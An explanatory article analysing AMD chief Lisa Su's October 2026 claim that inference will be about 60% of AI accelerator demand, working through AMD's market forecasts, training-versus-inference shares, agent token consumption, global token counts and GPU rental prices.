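# Lisa Su's October 2026 claim that inference will be about 60% of AI accelerator demand

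## What did Lisa Su say, and what do her terms mean?

Lisa Su is chair and chief executive of AMD (Advanced Micro Devices), an American company that designs processors for computers and, increasingly, for artificial intelligence. On October 12, 2026, she gave the opening keynote at the Open Compute Project's Global Summit in San Jose, California. She said 2026 was the year of inference, which means running finished AI models rather than training new ones. She expected inference to make up about 60% of the market, and said the real surge was coming from AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little human help. She also put the market for data center AI accelerators, the chips that do most of this computing, at close to $1.5 trillion in 2030.

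Two Chinese news services reported the 60%, each in its own translation. In the earlier report, 凤凰网's *AMD苏姿丰：2026将是“AI推理元年”，CPU市场需求将爆发式增长* (2026), a dispatch from the financial news agency Cailian Press, Su says that inference will in future reach 60% of the overall market. 金融界's *年内暴涨182%！AMD苏姿丰：2026将是“AI推理元年”* (2026), by the financial news service Gelonghui, appeared a few hours later and gives the figure as about 60% of the AI market. Neither report gives a year for the 60% or presents it as a share of the $1.5 trillion. Both headlines use the word *yuannian* (元年), the opening year of a reign or an era, which is grander than the remarks the two services attribute to Su, who says only that this year belongs to inference. She had used a similar number in English in July when talking about the world's AI computing capacity in 2026, according to Jander's *AMD Highlights Solutions for Agentic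 AI at Conference* (2026).

Cailian Press said only that the speech was on "Monday," US time. The exact date comes from Canal-AR's *Lisa Su en OCP 2026* (2026), an Argentine report on the keynote. It fits the summit's schedule, which NVIDIA (2026) lists as October 12 to 15 at the San Jose McEnery Convention Center. AMD has since posted a video of the keynote and an article summarizing it.

The Open Compute Project (OCP) is a community of companies that design data center hardware and openly share the specifications. Facebook, now Meta, started it in 2011 by publishing the designs of its own data centers so that anyone could use and improve them, as with open-source software. The designs cover servers, racks, storage, networks, power and cooling (Canal-AR). By 2025 the project had more than 500 member companies (Converge Digest, 2025). The 2026 summit drew a reported record of 15,000 people.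 Martin (2026), in *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements At OCP*, noted that the organizer was turning away anyone who had not registered, even people who had already booked travel.

Meta, Microsoft and Google, which are among the largest buyers of AI hardware, all take part in OCP, so Su was speaking in front of customers. Nvidia and Intel also talked about agents. Nvidia's keynote that Monday had "Open Infrastructure for Agentic AI" in its title, and Intel brought racks of processors that it was promoting for the same purpose. The agreement among three competitors is some evidence of where demand is going, though all three have products to sell if they are right.

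AMD's data center business mainly sells two kinds of chip. Its EPYC processors are CPUs (central processing units), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software in servers. Its Instinct chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once, the kind that make up most of an AI model. AMD also offers networking chips and ROCm, the software programmers need to use its GPUs. In July 2026 it launched Helios, which Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) describes as a rack-scale system, meaning a whole cabinet of GPUs, CPUs and networking that works as one machine. According to Gelonghui, the data center division's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, up 107% from a year earlier and 58% of AMD's total.

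### Training and inference

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and instructions for calculating with them. Training is the computing that sets or adjusts the parameters. In the first and longest stage, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, which predicts each next piece of text. A training program compares each prediction with what came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this on thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Inference is the computing that runs the finished model to produce output, without changing the parameters.

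Suppose a traveler photographs a menu and asks a phone app to translate it. The developer trained the app's model long before, in a data center, and paid for that training once. Inference happens in the few seconds before the translation appears, and again each time someone uses the app.

The amount of training therefore depends on how many models developers build and how large they make them, while the amount of inference depends on how many people and programs use the models, and how heavily. When Su called 2026 the year of inference, she was saying that use had become the bigger source of demand, not that training had stalled. AMD's (2026) slides for its July conference show computing for training growing fivefold each year since 2020, and Futurum Group's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) reported that Su still expected roughly that pace for advanced models.

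Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and inference less clear. Developers use it after the first long training run. The model writes many attempts at a task, such as writing code, and a program scores them. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. For the chips, generating those attempts is much the same job as answering a user, but it is part of training because its purpose is to change the model. Anyone who classifies computing by what the chip is doing, rather than by the purpose of the work, will count it as inference and get a higher inference share from the same machines. Neither Chinese report includes Su's rule for classifying it.

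### Tokens and agents

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The amount of inference is usually measured in tokens, and AI developers commonly charge for them. The translated menu might come to a few hundred tokens. The total also includes tokens the user never sees. According to NVIDIA's developer site, reasoning steps and exchanges between agents produce tokens too.

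In an agentic workload, a model plans, uses tools, reads the results and repeats, with little human input. A tool here is any other software the model can operate, such as a search engine or a booking site. AMD's July slides show this as a loop in which the model receives a request, reasons about it, and uses a tool or hands part of the job to a sub-agent (another copy of the model, or a different model, with a narrower task). The model then repeats the loop or returns a result.

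The traveler in Lisbon might instead ask an agent to book a table for six near the hotel, somewhere with vegetarian dishes. The agent searches for restaurants, reads several menus, checks opening hours, finds that its first choice is full, and tries another from the list. Each step is a new run of the model, so one request can lead to dozens of runs, and each run usually has to process the results of earlier ones.

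When an agent calls a finished model, that is inference, so Su's remark about agents does not describe a third kind of computing beside training and inference. The remark is best read as her reason for expecting inference to take such a large share. Agents also increase the work done by ordinary CPUs, which run the searches and bookings, and Su used the same speech to raise the prospects of AMD's EPYC line of CPUs.

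Agents' use of inference may be growing quickly without yet making up most of the total. NVIDIA, which has an incentive to emphasize agents, wrote that people's exchanges with AI had produced most tokens so far, and that exchanges between AI systems would produce most of them in the new era. Bob Venero, who runs the technology reseller Future Tech Enterprise, told Martin that companies "blew through their token budgets" after letting agents run without controls. His customers are now looking for ways to limit the cost. Venero's account supports Su on the direction of demand, but it also gives a small reason not to extrapolate the growth too far.

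### The accelerator market and AMD's forecasts

An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI models. It can be a GPU, like AMD's Instinct or Nvidia's products, or a custom chip, like the TPU that Google designs for its own data centers. AMD's forecast includes both, though Futurum Group reported that AMD expects GPUs to remain the vast majority.

The $1.5 trillion is a total addressable market, or TAM, which is a seller's estimate of what all buyers will spend in a year on a kind of product, whoever supplies it. It is therefore not a forecast of AMD's own sales. Most of the money now goes to other suppliers, since Nvidia is far ahead of AMD in revenue from AI infrastructure, as Martin notes. AMD makes the projection itself and chooses what to include.

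AMD has raised its market forecast in steps. In a June 2025 keynote, Su said that AMD had forecast $500 billion for 2028 a year earlier, and that many analysts had found that number very large (AMD, 2025). In July 2026, AMD extended the forecast to 2030 and projected growth from about $200 billion in 2025 to about $1.4 trillion. In October, Su raised the 2030 figure to close to $1.5 trillion.

Most of the increase from $500 billion to $1.4 trillion comes from the two extra years. Converge Digest (2025) reported that AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, described the older forecast at the OCP summit in October 2025 as growth of 60% a year from $45 billion in 2023. Another two years at that rate would take $500 billion to about $1.28 trillion. The newer forecast assumes slower growth, a little over 45% a year, from a higher starting point. At a steady 60% a year, the market would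 have reached only about $115 billion in 2025, but AMD now puts it at about $200 billion for that year. If AMD has kept its definition the same, the market has grown faster than a forecast that analysts once thought was too big. Some of the small final increase, from about $1.4 trillion to nearly $1.5 trillion, may be rounding.

Su's other large figures are for wider markets and are easy to mix up. In May 2026 she told an audience in Taipei that AI infrastructure as a whole could pass $1 trillion within three to four years, according to New Kerala's *AMD CEO* (2026). In July she spoke of $2 trillion for AI computing in 2030, which Jander broke down into about $1.4 trillion for accelerators, $200 billion for server CPUs and the rest for everything else.

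All of these figures come from AMD, which gains if people believe them. A bigger expected market supports its share price and encourages customers to reserve chips early. Gelonghui reported that Su said at the summit that AMD needs more advanced wafer capacity (the factory output its chips are made from) and is planning supply three to five years ahead. Manufacturers are more likely to build that capacity if they share her view of 2030.

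Still, Su has information that most forecasters lack, because the biggest users of AI tell AMD what they plan to buy. According to figures compiled by Converge Digest (2026), by July 2026 OpenAI and Meta had each agreed to take up to 6 gigawatts of AMD hardware, and Anthropic up to 2 gigawatts. The industry measures very large orders by the electric power the machines will draw. Customers can end up taking less than these maximums, but the agreements suggest that the forecast is based on conversations with buyers as well as on a growth rate.

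AMD labels statements like this "forward-looking," a term from US securities law for expectations that may prove wrong. With the label, AMD warns investors not to treat the forecast as a promise and gains some protection in court if the market falls short of it.

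## What is the 60 percent a share of?

Su has used the 60% figure for two different quantities. At AMD's conference in San Francisco on July 23, 2026, she said she expected inference to take up "roughly 60% of the global AI compute capacity" in 2026, according to *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), an unofficial transcript of the keynote. Jander quoted the same sentence. Su also said that 2026 was the first year in which the world was using more computing to run models than to train them. In October she used it for a share of a market, and 凤凰网's version of her remarks puts the 60% in the future without giving a date.

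The difference affects how anyone could check the number. The July statement is about machines that are running now, so the companies that own them could confirm or correct it from their own records. The October statement seems to be a forecast about money. The Chinese text calls inference a *yewu* (业务), a line of business, which also suggests money, though the translator may have chosen that word. Computing and spending can change at different rates, because newer chips do more work per dollar than older ones.

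### The slide behind the July figure

A slide from AMD's July keynote, headed "But Inference is Now the AI Workload," shows a "training vs inference split" in three steps. Inference rises from 40% to 50% to 60%, while training falls from 60% to 40%. Morgan (2026), in *The Money AMD Is Chasing With Its Rackscale AI System Roadmaps*, dated the steps to 2024, 2025 and 2026. Those dates agree with what Su said on stage, since an even split in 2025 would make 2026 the first year with inference ahead.

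Morgan, a co-founder of the trade publication The Next Platform, described the slide as a split of the AI accelerator market, whereas Su had spoken of computing capacity. Elsewhere in the article, he also treats the two as nearly the same, adding "(and therefore revenues)" when he recalls older projections that inference would need three or four times the compute of training. Anyone who follows chip sales could easily go from compute to revenue this way, and Su may have done so herself between July and October.

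The slides end with several pages of endnotes, which even list the firmware versions of AMD's test machines but give no source for the split between training and inference or for the market totals. The split therefore looks like AMD's own estimate, and a rough one, since every number in it is a multiple of ten. Morgan traced the keynote's figure for global token use to *State of the AI Economy*, a report by the research group Exponential View.

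Another slide in the set does divide spending between inference and training, in a chart of the accelerator market from 2025 to 2030. AMD prints the totals for the first and last years and the growth rate, but no dollar amounts for the two parts. Morgan remarked that readers could work out a ratio of training to inference revenue by analyzing the charts. So AMD has made a spending forecast by purpose, and Su may have drawn on it in October. But nobody outside AMD can confidently cite a 2030 split from that chart until the company publishes the underlying numbers.

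### One fleet, several shares

Inference's compute share is its fraction of the computing capacity in use. Its spending share is its fraction of the money buyers spend on accelerators in a year. People also compare inference with training by tokens processed or electricity consumed. For the same machines, inference's share can differ depending on the measure.

A hypothetical developer runs ten accelerators around the clock. Six are old, and each does 1 unit of computing and draws 1 kilowatt. The other four, bought this year, cost $50,000 each, do 3 units each and draw 2 kilowatts each. The developer uses the six old chips and one new one to serve its users, and the other three to train its next model. Suppose also that a token takes three times as much computing in training as in inference, because the training software must calculate corrections to the model as well as run it.

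| What the developer counts | Inference | Training | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 9 units | 9 units | 50% |
| Electricity | 8 kW | 6 kW | 57% |
| Tokens processed (relative) | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| Money spent on chips this year | $50,000 | $150,000 | 25% |

All of these answers are correct. The spending share is the lowest because the developer gave most of its new chips to training and used the old ones to serve users. If it had too few chips to keep up with its users, it might give most of the new chips to serving them instead, and the spending share would jump.

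Capacity also differs from work done. If the serving chips sat idle half the time while the training chips ran constantly, inference would account for only a third of the developer's calculations but still half of its capacity. Su's July figure is about capacity. One of AMD's slides contrasts chatbots, for which demand "spikes, then idles," with agents that run all the time. A move from chatbots to agents could therefore raise inference's share of the work even if no chips were reassigned.

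AMD's share of the server CPU market also depends on what is counted. In the first quarter of 2026, it was 46.2% by revenue (shown on the slide as 46%) but 33.2% by number of chips, according to Mercury Research figures cited in AMD's endnotes.

The spending share for accelerators is also hard to measure because sales records do not show what a chip will be used for. AMD lists the MI455X, its newest large GPU, for both training and inference, and in July Su introduced Helios as a machine built to train and run the most demanding models. A customer can train models on a rack and later use it to serve users. Any estimate of how spending divides between training and inference therefore needs either an assumption about how buyers will use the machines or a great deal of information from the buyers. AMD probably has some of that information, given the size of its contracts.

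### How far apart can the shares be?

For the industry as a whole, the compute share and the spending share are probably closer together than in the ten-chip example, because the world's AI chips are so new. In her keynote at the CES trade show, Su estimated that global AI computing grew from about one zettaflop (a billion trillion calculations a second) in 2022 to more than a hundred in 2025, according to Rev's transcript, *AMD at CES 2026*. A hundredfold rise in three years means multiplying by about 4.6 each year.

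At that pace, more than three-quarters of the capacity at the end of a year is less than a year old. If inference's share of the total rises from 50% to 60% over the year and no chip switches between training and inference, about 63% of the new capacity must go to inference. If owners instead move every older chip to inference, as developers might when they save the newest hardware for training, inference still needs about half of the new capacity. So if a unit of computing costs much the same for both purposes, a compute share of 60% in 2026 would correspond to a spending share between about 50% and the low 60s. The two shares could differ more if the stock of chips grew more slowly.

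This makes switching from a share of capacity to a share of the market less of a problem for 2026 than it first appears. It helps much less for 2030, when the stock may be growing more slowly and buyers may be choosing different chips for training and inference.

AMD's presentations don't use "market" consistently. CRN Asia's *AMD sees ‘very clear path’ to double-digit share* pointed out that the $500 billion Su gave in June 2025 covered only accelerators, while the $1 trillion for 2030 she gave that November also included CPUs and networking parts. Both figures were for chips. The Next Platform's *AMD* (2025) noted that the November total excluded the value of finished systems and software but included the high-bandwidth memory that AMD buys and resells with its GPUs. Higher memory prices can therefore increase the November total without adding any computing.

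The accelerator market is still the best candidate for October's 60%, because it is the one AMD's slides divide into training and inference. AMD's CPU chart is divided into general-purpose servers, machines that host GPUs, and agentic work. If the 60% refers to accelerators, it comes to $900 billion of a $1.5 trillion market. Sixty percent of AMD's broadest total, about $2 trillion for all the kinds of computing it sells into, would be $1.2 trillion, and neither Chinese report attributes a sum like that to Su.

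### Training would boom as well

To see what the October figures imply, we can assume that the 60% applies to 2030 and that buyers split their spending evenly between training and inference in 2025, as the slide shows.

| | 2025 | 2030 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | $100 billion | $900 billion | 55% |
| Training | $100 billion | $600 billion | 43% |
| All accelerators | $200 billion | $1,500 billion | 50% |

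Spending on training would grow sixfold between 2025 and 2030, reaching three times what buyers spent on all accelerators in 2025. This is because training would still have a 40% share of a much larger market.

The even split in 2025 is the weakest part of the calculation, because it may be a share of compute rather than spending. A different starting split doesn't change the result much. If only 40% of the money went to inference in 2025, spending on training would grow by 38% a year instead of 43%.

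The total matters more. In *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy*, TBR, an analyst firm that expects AMD to take market share from Nvidia, calls the July estimate of $1.4 trillion a best-case scenario. If the market were $1 trillion with the same split, training spending would still reach $400 billion, four times the 2025 level, growing about 32% a year.

Su expects both inference and training to grow because of a loop she described in July, in which better models attract more use, more use requires more computing, and more computing produces better models. If she is right, growth in either one increases demand for the other, so it is reasonable to expect a fairly stable split. But on the slide she showed that day, the split is changing fast.

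### Ten points a year cannot continue

Inference's share rose by ten percentage points in each step on AMD's slide. At that rate, it would reach 70% in 2027 and 100% by 2030, leaving no computing to train new models. Nobody expects that, so the increases have to slow before then.

A better way to extend the slide is to use the ratio of inference to training. It was 2 to 3 in 2024, 1 to 1 in 2025 and 3 to 2 in 2026, so it has grown by half each year. If that continued, the ratio would pass 2 to 1 in 2027 and reach about 7.6 to 1 in 2030, when inference would have 88% of the total. If these shares apply to money, training would get about $175 billion of a $1.5 trillion market in 2030 and grow by only 12% a year. If inference stayed at 60% instead, training would get $600 billion, so the result depends heavily on whether the trend continues. The three rounded numbers AMD chose to show are far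 too few to establish a trend.

"60% in future" is therefore hard to read as a continuation of the slide. Either AMD expects the share to level off at the value it has only just reached, or Su was repeating the estimate for 2026. She might also have meant share of money in October and share of computing in July, with inference's share of money lagging behind its share of computing. But that lag should be short, because capacity is growing several-fold a year.

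If the share levelled off, spending on training would also grow in an odd pattern. If the accelerator market grows steadily, it will be worth about $300 billion in 2026. Inference would get 60% of that, or $180 billion, up 80% in one year, while training would get $120 billion, up only 20%. Both would then grow by about 50% a year for the next four years. Growth in training spending would therefore slow sharply in the year that Su called the year of inference, then speed up again just as sharply. That could happen, but AMD would need to explain why.

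The computing figures are also hard to reconcile. AMD says the computing behind advanced models is growing fivefold a year. If all training grew that quickly in 2026 while inference rose from half of capacity to 60%, total capacity would have to grow more than sixfold that year, well above the recent rate of 4.6-fold a year. The fivefold figure probably describes the largest training runs, while the rest of training is growing more slowly.

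### The forecast of June 2025

In the June 2025 keynote, Su predicted that inference would "grow more than 80% a year for the next few years," according to AMD's own transcript (AMD, 2025). She did not specify what measure of inference would grow at that rate. The sentence follows her forecast of a market above $500 billion in 2028, which suggests she meant dollars, but it ends by calling inference the largest driver of AI compute, so she may have meant the amount of computing.

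If the 80% annual growth is in dollars, it is too fast to last until 2030. Inference spending would grow from $100 billion in 2025 to $1.9 trillion, more than AMD's forecast for the whole accelerator market. The rate could hold for a shorter period, which is consistent with "the next few years." Three years at 80% would bring inference spending to about $583 billion in 2028, and it would then reach $900 billion in 2030 by growing 24% a year.

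The forecast is much more likely to refer to dollars than to computing. Su said at CES that the world's AI computing had been growing more than fourfold a year and needed to grow another hundredfold over the next few years. An 80% rise in computing for inference would have been a sharp slowdown.

It also fits how industry analysts understood her. Four days after the keynote, Eastwood, Hines and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Advancing AI 2025*, a note for the market research firm IDC, that AMD expected inference to make up two-thirds of the 2028 market and to grow at more than 80% a year.

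Those numbers are consistent. Two-thirds of $500 billion is about $333 billion. Working backward at growth rates of 80% a year for inference and AMD's 60% a year for the whole market gives about $57 billion out of $122 billion in 2025, or 47%, which is close to the even split AMD later showed for that year. At the same rates, inference reaches about 60% in 2027. If the compute share and the spending share are as close as they seem to be, Su's July 2026 estimate is therefore about a year ahead of what AMD expected in mid-2025.

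A later AMD infographic says that inference will make up two-thirds of "AI workloads" and credits the IDC note, but IDC was relaying AMD's own projection. AMD also changed what the number measured, since IDC had described a share of a market. A workload could mean a computing job, a customer's application or an amount of processing, so nobody can test the infographic's claim.

### Few outside estimates to compare

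The estimates discussed so far all come from AMD. Morgan's ratio of three or four to one predates the boom in generative AI. It works out to 75% or 80% of computing, well above Su's 60%. Morgan said in July 2026 that the industry was "not quite there yet," but gave no date for when it would be.

The Next Platform also tried to separate spending on training and inference chips in June 2025, starting from AMD's market forecasts. It called the work "a lot of witchcraft" and marked its figures as its own estimates. TBR questions the size of the market but doesn't address the split between training and inference. Su's 60% is less likely to be too high than these headlines might suggest, since both the older projections and AMD's own 2025 forecast for 2028 put inference's eventual share above it.

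That last comparison is the best clue to what Su meant in October. In mid-2025, AMD projected that inference's share would be two-thirds in 2028. If Su was now forecasting 60% for 2030, AMD had lowered its forecast for that share during a year when inference was running ahead of plan, and she announced the reduction in a speech about how fast inference was growing. It is much more likely that she was repeating July's estimate for 2026, and that "market" and "in future" came from loose phrasing or translation.

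On that reading, the 60% and the $1.5 trillion refer to different years, so the $900 billion for inference in 2030 is not her forecast. Her claim becomes more modest and easier to check, because it depends on how the owners of AI chips are using them now.

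## How does the use of AI turn into demand for accelerators?

The companies that own most AI chips rarely say how many of those chips train models and how many serve users, but several publish how many tokens they process. Outsiders can use engineers' rules of thumb to convert tokens into calculations and calculations into chips, and so try to estimate how much of the world's AI computing goes to inference.

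### From a request to a chip

Inference takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, for each parameter used to process a token. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses this count to estimate how many tokens the world's chips could produce.

The rule counts only the parameters that the model uses for a given token. Developers build many large models out of sections called experts, and each token passes through just a few of them. The open model Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. The rule also leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, so the rule underestimates the computation needed for very long documents.

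Suppose the traveler's translation app runs a model with 100 billion active parameters, and a menu is 500 tokens long. The translation takes 100 trillion operations. AMD rates the MI455X at 20 petaflops, or 20,000 trillion operations a second, for 8-bit numbers. No chip reaches its rated speed in practice, and the fraction it reaches is called its utilization. At 30% utilization, one MI455X could translate 60 menus a second.

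If a million people each translated ten menus a day, two chips could do all the work. A real service would need more, because the owner has to install enough chips for the busiest hour. Even so, short requests like these would never fill the data centers that AMD's customers are building.

### When serving overtakes training

Training takes more computation per token than inference. The chips first run the token through the model, which takes 2 operations per active parameter, and then work backward to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more. The standard approximation is therefore 6 operations per active parameter per training token.

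For a model with N active parameters, a training run on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and processing T tokens for users takes about 2NT. Serving therefore takes more operations than the training run once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it trained on, whatever the model's size.

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2×10^25 operations. Serving users takes as many operations once the model has processed 60 trillion tokens for them. Epoch AI cites reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used that many tokens in a month. One corporate customer could therefore use as much computation in a month as training did, if the model had to process every token afresh.

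For inference to make up 60% of operations, T has to be 4.5 times D, or 90 trillion tokens in this example. But Su's July figure was about capacity, and training usually keeps chips busier than serving does. If training ran at 30% utilization and inference at 10%, each inference operation would occupy a chip for three times as long as a training operation. Then 30 trillion tokens would give inference 60% of the chips.

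The crossover concerns only one training run. Developers also run experiments, train models they never release, and use reinforcement learning. For each token of an attempt, reinforcement learning takes about 2 operations per parameter to generate the token and up to 6 more to learn from it. A developer can therefore pass the crossover on every model it sells and still use most of its chips for training.

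### Why agents use so many tokens

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. This can lengthen its output from hundreds of tokens to tens of thousands, according to the newsletter Interconnects (2025). Output that is a hundred times as long takes at least a hundred times as much computing to generate, even if the user sees only the last few lines.

Agents use far more tokens than chat does. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the tokens eight models used on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, with each model trying each problem four times. On average, a task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a single coding question. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a summary of the Exponential View report that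 AMD drew on, gives the averages as 4.17 million tokens for the agent, 3,390 for the conversation and 1,190 for the question.

Nearly all the extra tokens are input. At each step, the agent's software resends the whole history to the model: the instructions, the files it has opened, the results of its tests and everything it has written so far. Suppose each step adds 3,000 tokens and the agent takes 50 steps. The model processes 3,000 tokens at the first step, 6,000 at the second and 150,000 at the last. That adds up to about 3.8 million tokens, although the finished history is only 150,000 tokens long.

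For a model with 100 billion active parameters, processing 4.17 million tokens would occupy the MI455X from the menu example for over two minutes. If a million people each gave an agent ten such tasks a day, they would need about 16,000 chips rather than two.

That is an upper estimate, because providers avoid most of the repeated reading. They keep a KV cache, which stores the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, and load it at the next step. In the 50-step example, a perfect cache would leave 150,000 tokens to process, about 44 times as many as in the average conversation, down from more than 1,000 times as many. The cache still takes up memory, and the chip has to read it for every new token it generates.

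Output tokens grew much less than total tokens. *Observations on AI agent token consumption*, by a company that monitors its customers' use of AI tools, puts the experiment's input-to-output ratio at about 153 to 1 for agents and 1.33 to 1 for conversations. The agents therefore wrote about 27,000 tokens per task, around 19 times as many as a model wrote in a conversation.

*The token gap* (2026), from the provider Umans AI, reports an extreme case. One customer sent nearly 11 billion input tokens on June 29, 2026, and 99% of them were read from the cache. Without the cache, a model with 100 billion active parameters would have kept four MI455Xs busy all day at 30% utilization to process them all. The uncached 1% would have taken one chip about an hour.

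Agents also waste some of the tokens they use. Bai and colleagues found that, across a model's four runs on a problem, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest and could be as much as 30 times the lowest. Beyond a moderate number of tokens, using more did not make success more likely. In the runs that used more tokens, the agents kept opening and editing the same files. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 on the same problems. A better agent could do the same work with far fewer tokens, although people might respond by giving it more to do.

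Agents still account for a minority of AI use by one measure. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, the share of prompts that led to a tool call rose from about 5% in January 2026 to about 15% by the middle of the year, according to The Business Engineer. But agents' prompts tend to be long, so agents probably account for a larger share of tokens.

### How many tokens does the world process?

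Su said in July that the world was using more than 35 quadrillion tokens a month (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion), according to Converge Digest's *AMD Puts Helios Into Production as AI Reshapes Data Centers* (2026). AMD's slide shows a 158-fold rise in two years, or nearly 13-fold a year. Morgan dated Exponential View's figure of 35 quadrillion to February 2026 and thought the total would be well past 50 quadrillion by the end of July if the trend continued.

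Morgan described these as tokens that models "consumed or generated," so the figure includes input as well as output. Exponential View also tracks output separately. Between January 2025 and April 2026, total tokens grew about 39-fold and output about 30-fold, because input and reasoning tokens grew faster. The Business Engineer explains that Exponential View estimated AI revenue by building financial models of more than 1,000 companies and removing money counted twice. But neither it nor AMD's endnotes explain how Exponential View calculated the token total or how it treated cached tokens. Providers usually bill for cached tokens, though at a discount, so a total based on providers' own counts would probably include them in full.

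In May 2026, Epoch AI cited Exponential View for a much lower version of the estimate, 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 13 quadrillion a month. If that was the last quarter of 2025, growth could explain much of the gap. At the 14-fold annual growth that The Business Engineer reports, 13 quadrillion in November would become about 26 quadrillion in February. If it was the first quarter of 2026, the two figures conflict.

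Revenue is another reason to be cautious about the total of 35 quadrillion tokens a month. The Business Engineer puts the average price at about $2 per million tokens and the AI industry's revenue at $175 billion a year. At that price, the tokens would be worth $840 billion a year. Either the total is too high, or most of the tokens are free to the user, like the summaries in Google's search results, or much cheaper than average, like cached input.

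Companies' own token counts should be more reliable, but each company counts something different. For October 2025, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* gives Google's total across all its services but OpenAI's for its API alone (the connection through which other companies' software uses a model). Rijo (2026) reports Google's latest API count in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The figure for ByteDance's Doubao comes from *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, a newsletter from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE). The venture capital firm a16z published OpenRouter's traffic, and the investor Tunguz quoted Microsoft's count from its earnings announcement.

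| Who and what | When | Tokens a month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all services | October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion | PYMNTS |
| Google, all services | May 2026 | about 3.2 quadrillion | Epoch AI |
| Google, API only | October 2026 | about 1.4 quadrillion | Rijo |
| ByteDance, Doubao | April 2026 | over 3.6 quadrillion | SUFE |
| OpenAI, API only | October 2025 | about 0.26 quadrillion | PYMNTS |
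| OpenRouter | December 2025 | over 0.03 quadrillion | a16z |
| Microsoft | Early 2025 | 0.05 quadrillion | Tunguz |

The companies published some of these figures per second, minute or day, and the table converts them to 30-day months. Doubao's figures are less comparable with the others. SUFE attributes most of the growth in Doubao's tokens to AI-generated video, and a single video can use tens of millions of tokens.

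Google and ByteDance together processed about 7 quadrillion tokens a month in spring 2026, and Anthropic may have added around 2 quadrillion. Meta used 70 trillion tokens in February, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Meta made up 3% to 5% of Anthropic's business. If all of Meta's tokens went through Anthropic and made up a similar share of its total, Anthropic was processing between 1.4 and 2.3 quadrillion a month.

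To reach 35 quadrillion tokens a month, the remaining usage would have to be about 26 quadrillion, eight times as much as Google processes. ChatGPT must be a large part of that, since OpenAI's count leaves it out, and many companies run open models on their own machines without reporting their usage. But 26 quadrillion is still a lot to account for. The investment research site I/O Fund put the world total at about 370 trillion tokens a day, or 11 quadrillion a month, which is easier to reconcile with the published counts. It also cited a Goldman Sachs forecast of 47 quadrillion a month for 2028. If Exponential View is right, the world had already reached three-quarters of that in February 2026.

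The published counts all show use growing fast, but Google's growth has slowed. Its monthly total rose from 480 trillion tokens in spring 2025 to 1.3 quadrillion that October, a rate of more than tenfold a year. From then until May 2026, it grew at a little under fivefold a year. Google's API traffic rose 40% in the three months before Rijo's report, a rate of just under fourfold a year.

That is close to how fast the supply of computing is growing. Epoch AI estimated that the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year while demand was growing about tenfold. Demand can't grow that much faster than capacity for long without higher prices or limits on use. Google's token count may now be growing only as fast as the company can install chips, or its customers' demand may be growing more slowly.

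### What chips cost to rent

Rental prices help distinguish between these explanations. If demand were weakening, companies with spare accelerators would have to charge less to rent them out. Nvidia's H100 is a good test because it went on sale in 2022, and chips normally lose value as better ones appear.

According to The Business Engineer, a one-year contract for an H100 cost $3.05 an hour early on and fell to $1.70 in mid-2025, when people feared that the industry had built too much. After two quarters of increases, the price reached $2.40 by mid-2026. In early September 2026, shorter rentals reached $3.28 an hour on a measure from Ornn, a trading platform for AI computing. The Korean article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that this was up 22% in a month. Companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips were turning to the older H100.

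The provider Nebius then raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17% to 21% from October 1 (Scott, 2026). Renting a B200 cost $6.75 an hour in early September by Ornn's measure, and $9.52 by November 28 according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If the two measures are comparable, the price rose by about 40% in less than three months.

These figures may not be comparable. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October, actual H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while providers advertised a median price of $3.53. Over the 30 days before the Korean report, the H100's price moved between the mid-$2 range and just over $3. Weekly changes therefore mean little, but every measure from autumn 2026 is well above the 2025 low.

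So computing is scarce, and Google's slower growth is probably due at least partly to a shortage of chips. Some of the price increase may come from costs, since Morgan noted that memory, processors and networking parts were also getting more expensive. The Korean report says renters use the H100 for both inference and training, so the prices don't show how much demand comes from each.

Spending figures have the same limitation. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimated in a Bank of Canada paper, *Measuring the AI Economy*, that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% in both 2024 and 2025, while capacity grew by more than 200% a year. Their estimate is good independent evidence of a boom in demand for accelerators, but it combines inference with training and research, so it doesn't show which use drove the boom.

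### How many chips would 35 quadrillion tokens need?

At 35 quadrillion tokens a month, the world processes about 13.5 billion tokens a second. If the average model has 100 billion active parameters, processing them takes 2.7 zettaflops (a zettaflop is a million petaflops). An MI455X running at 30% of its rated 20 petaflops delivers 6 petaflops, so the world would need about 450,000 chips. At 3% utilization, it would need 4.5 million.

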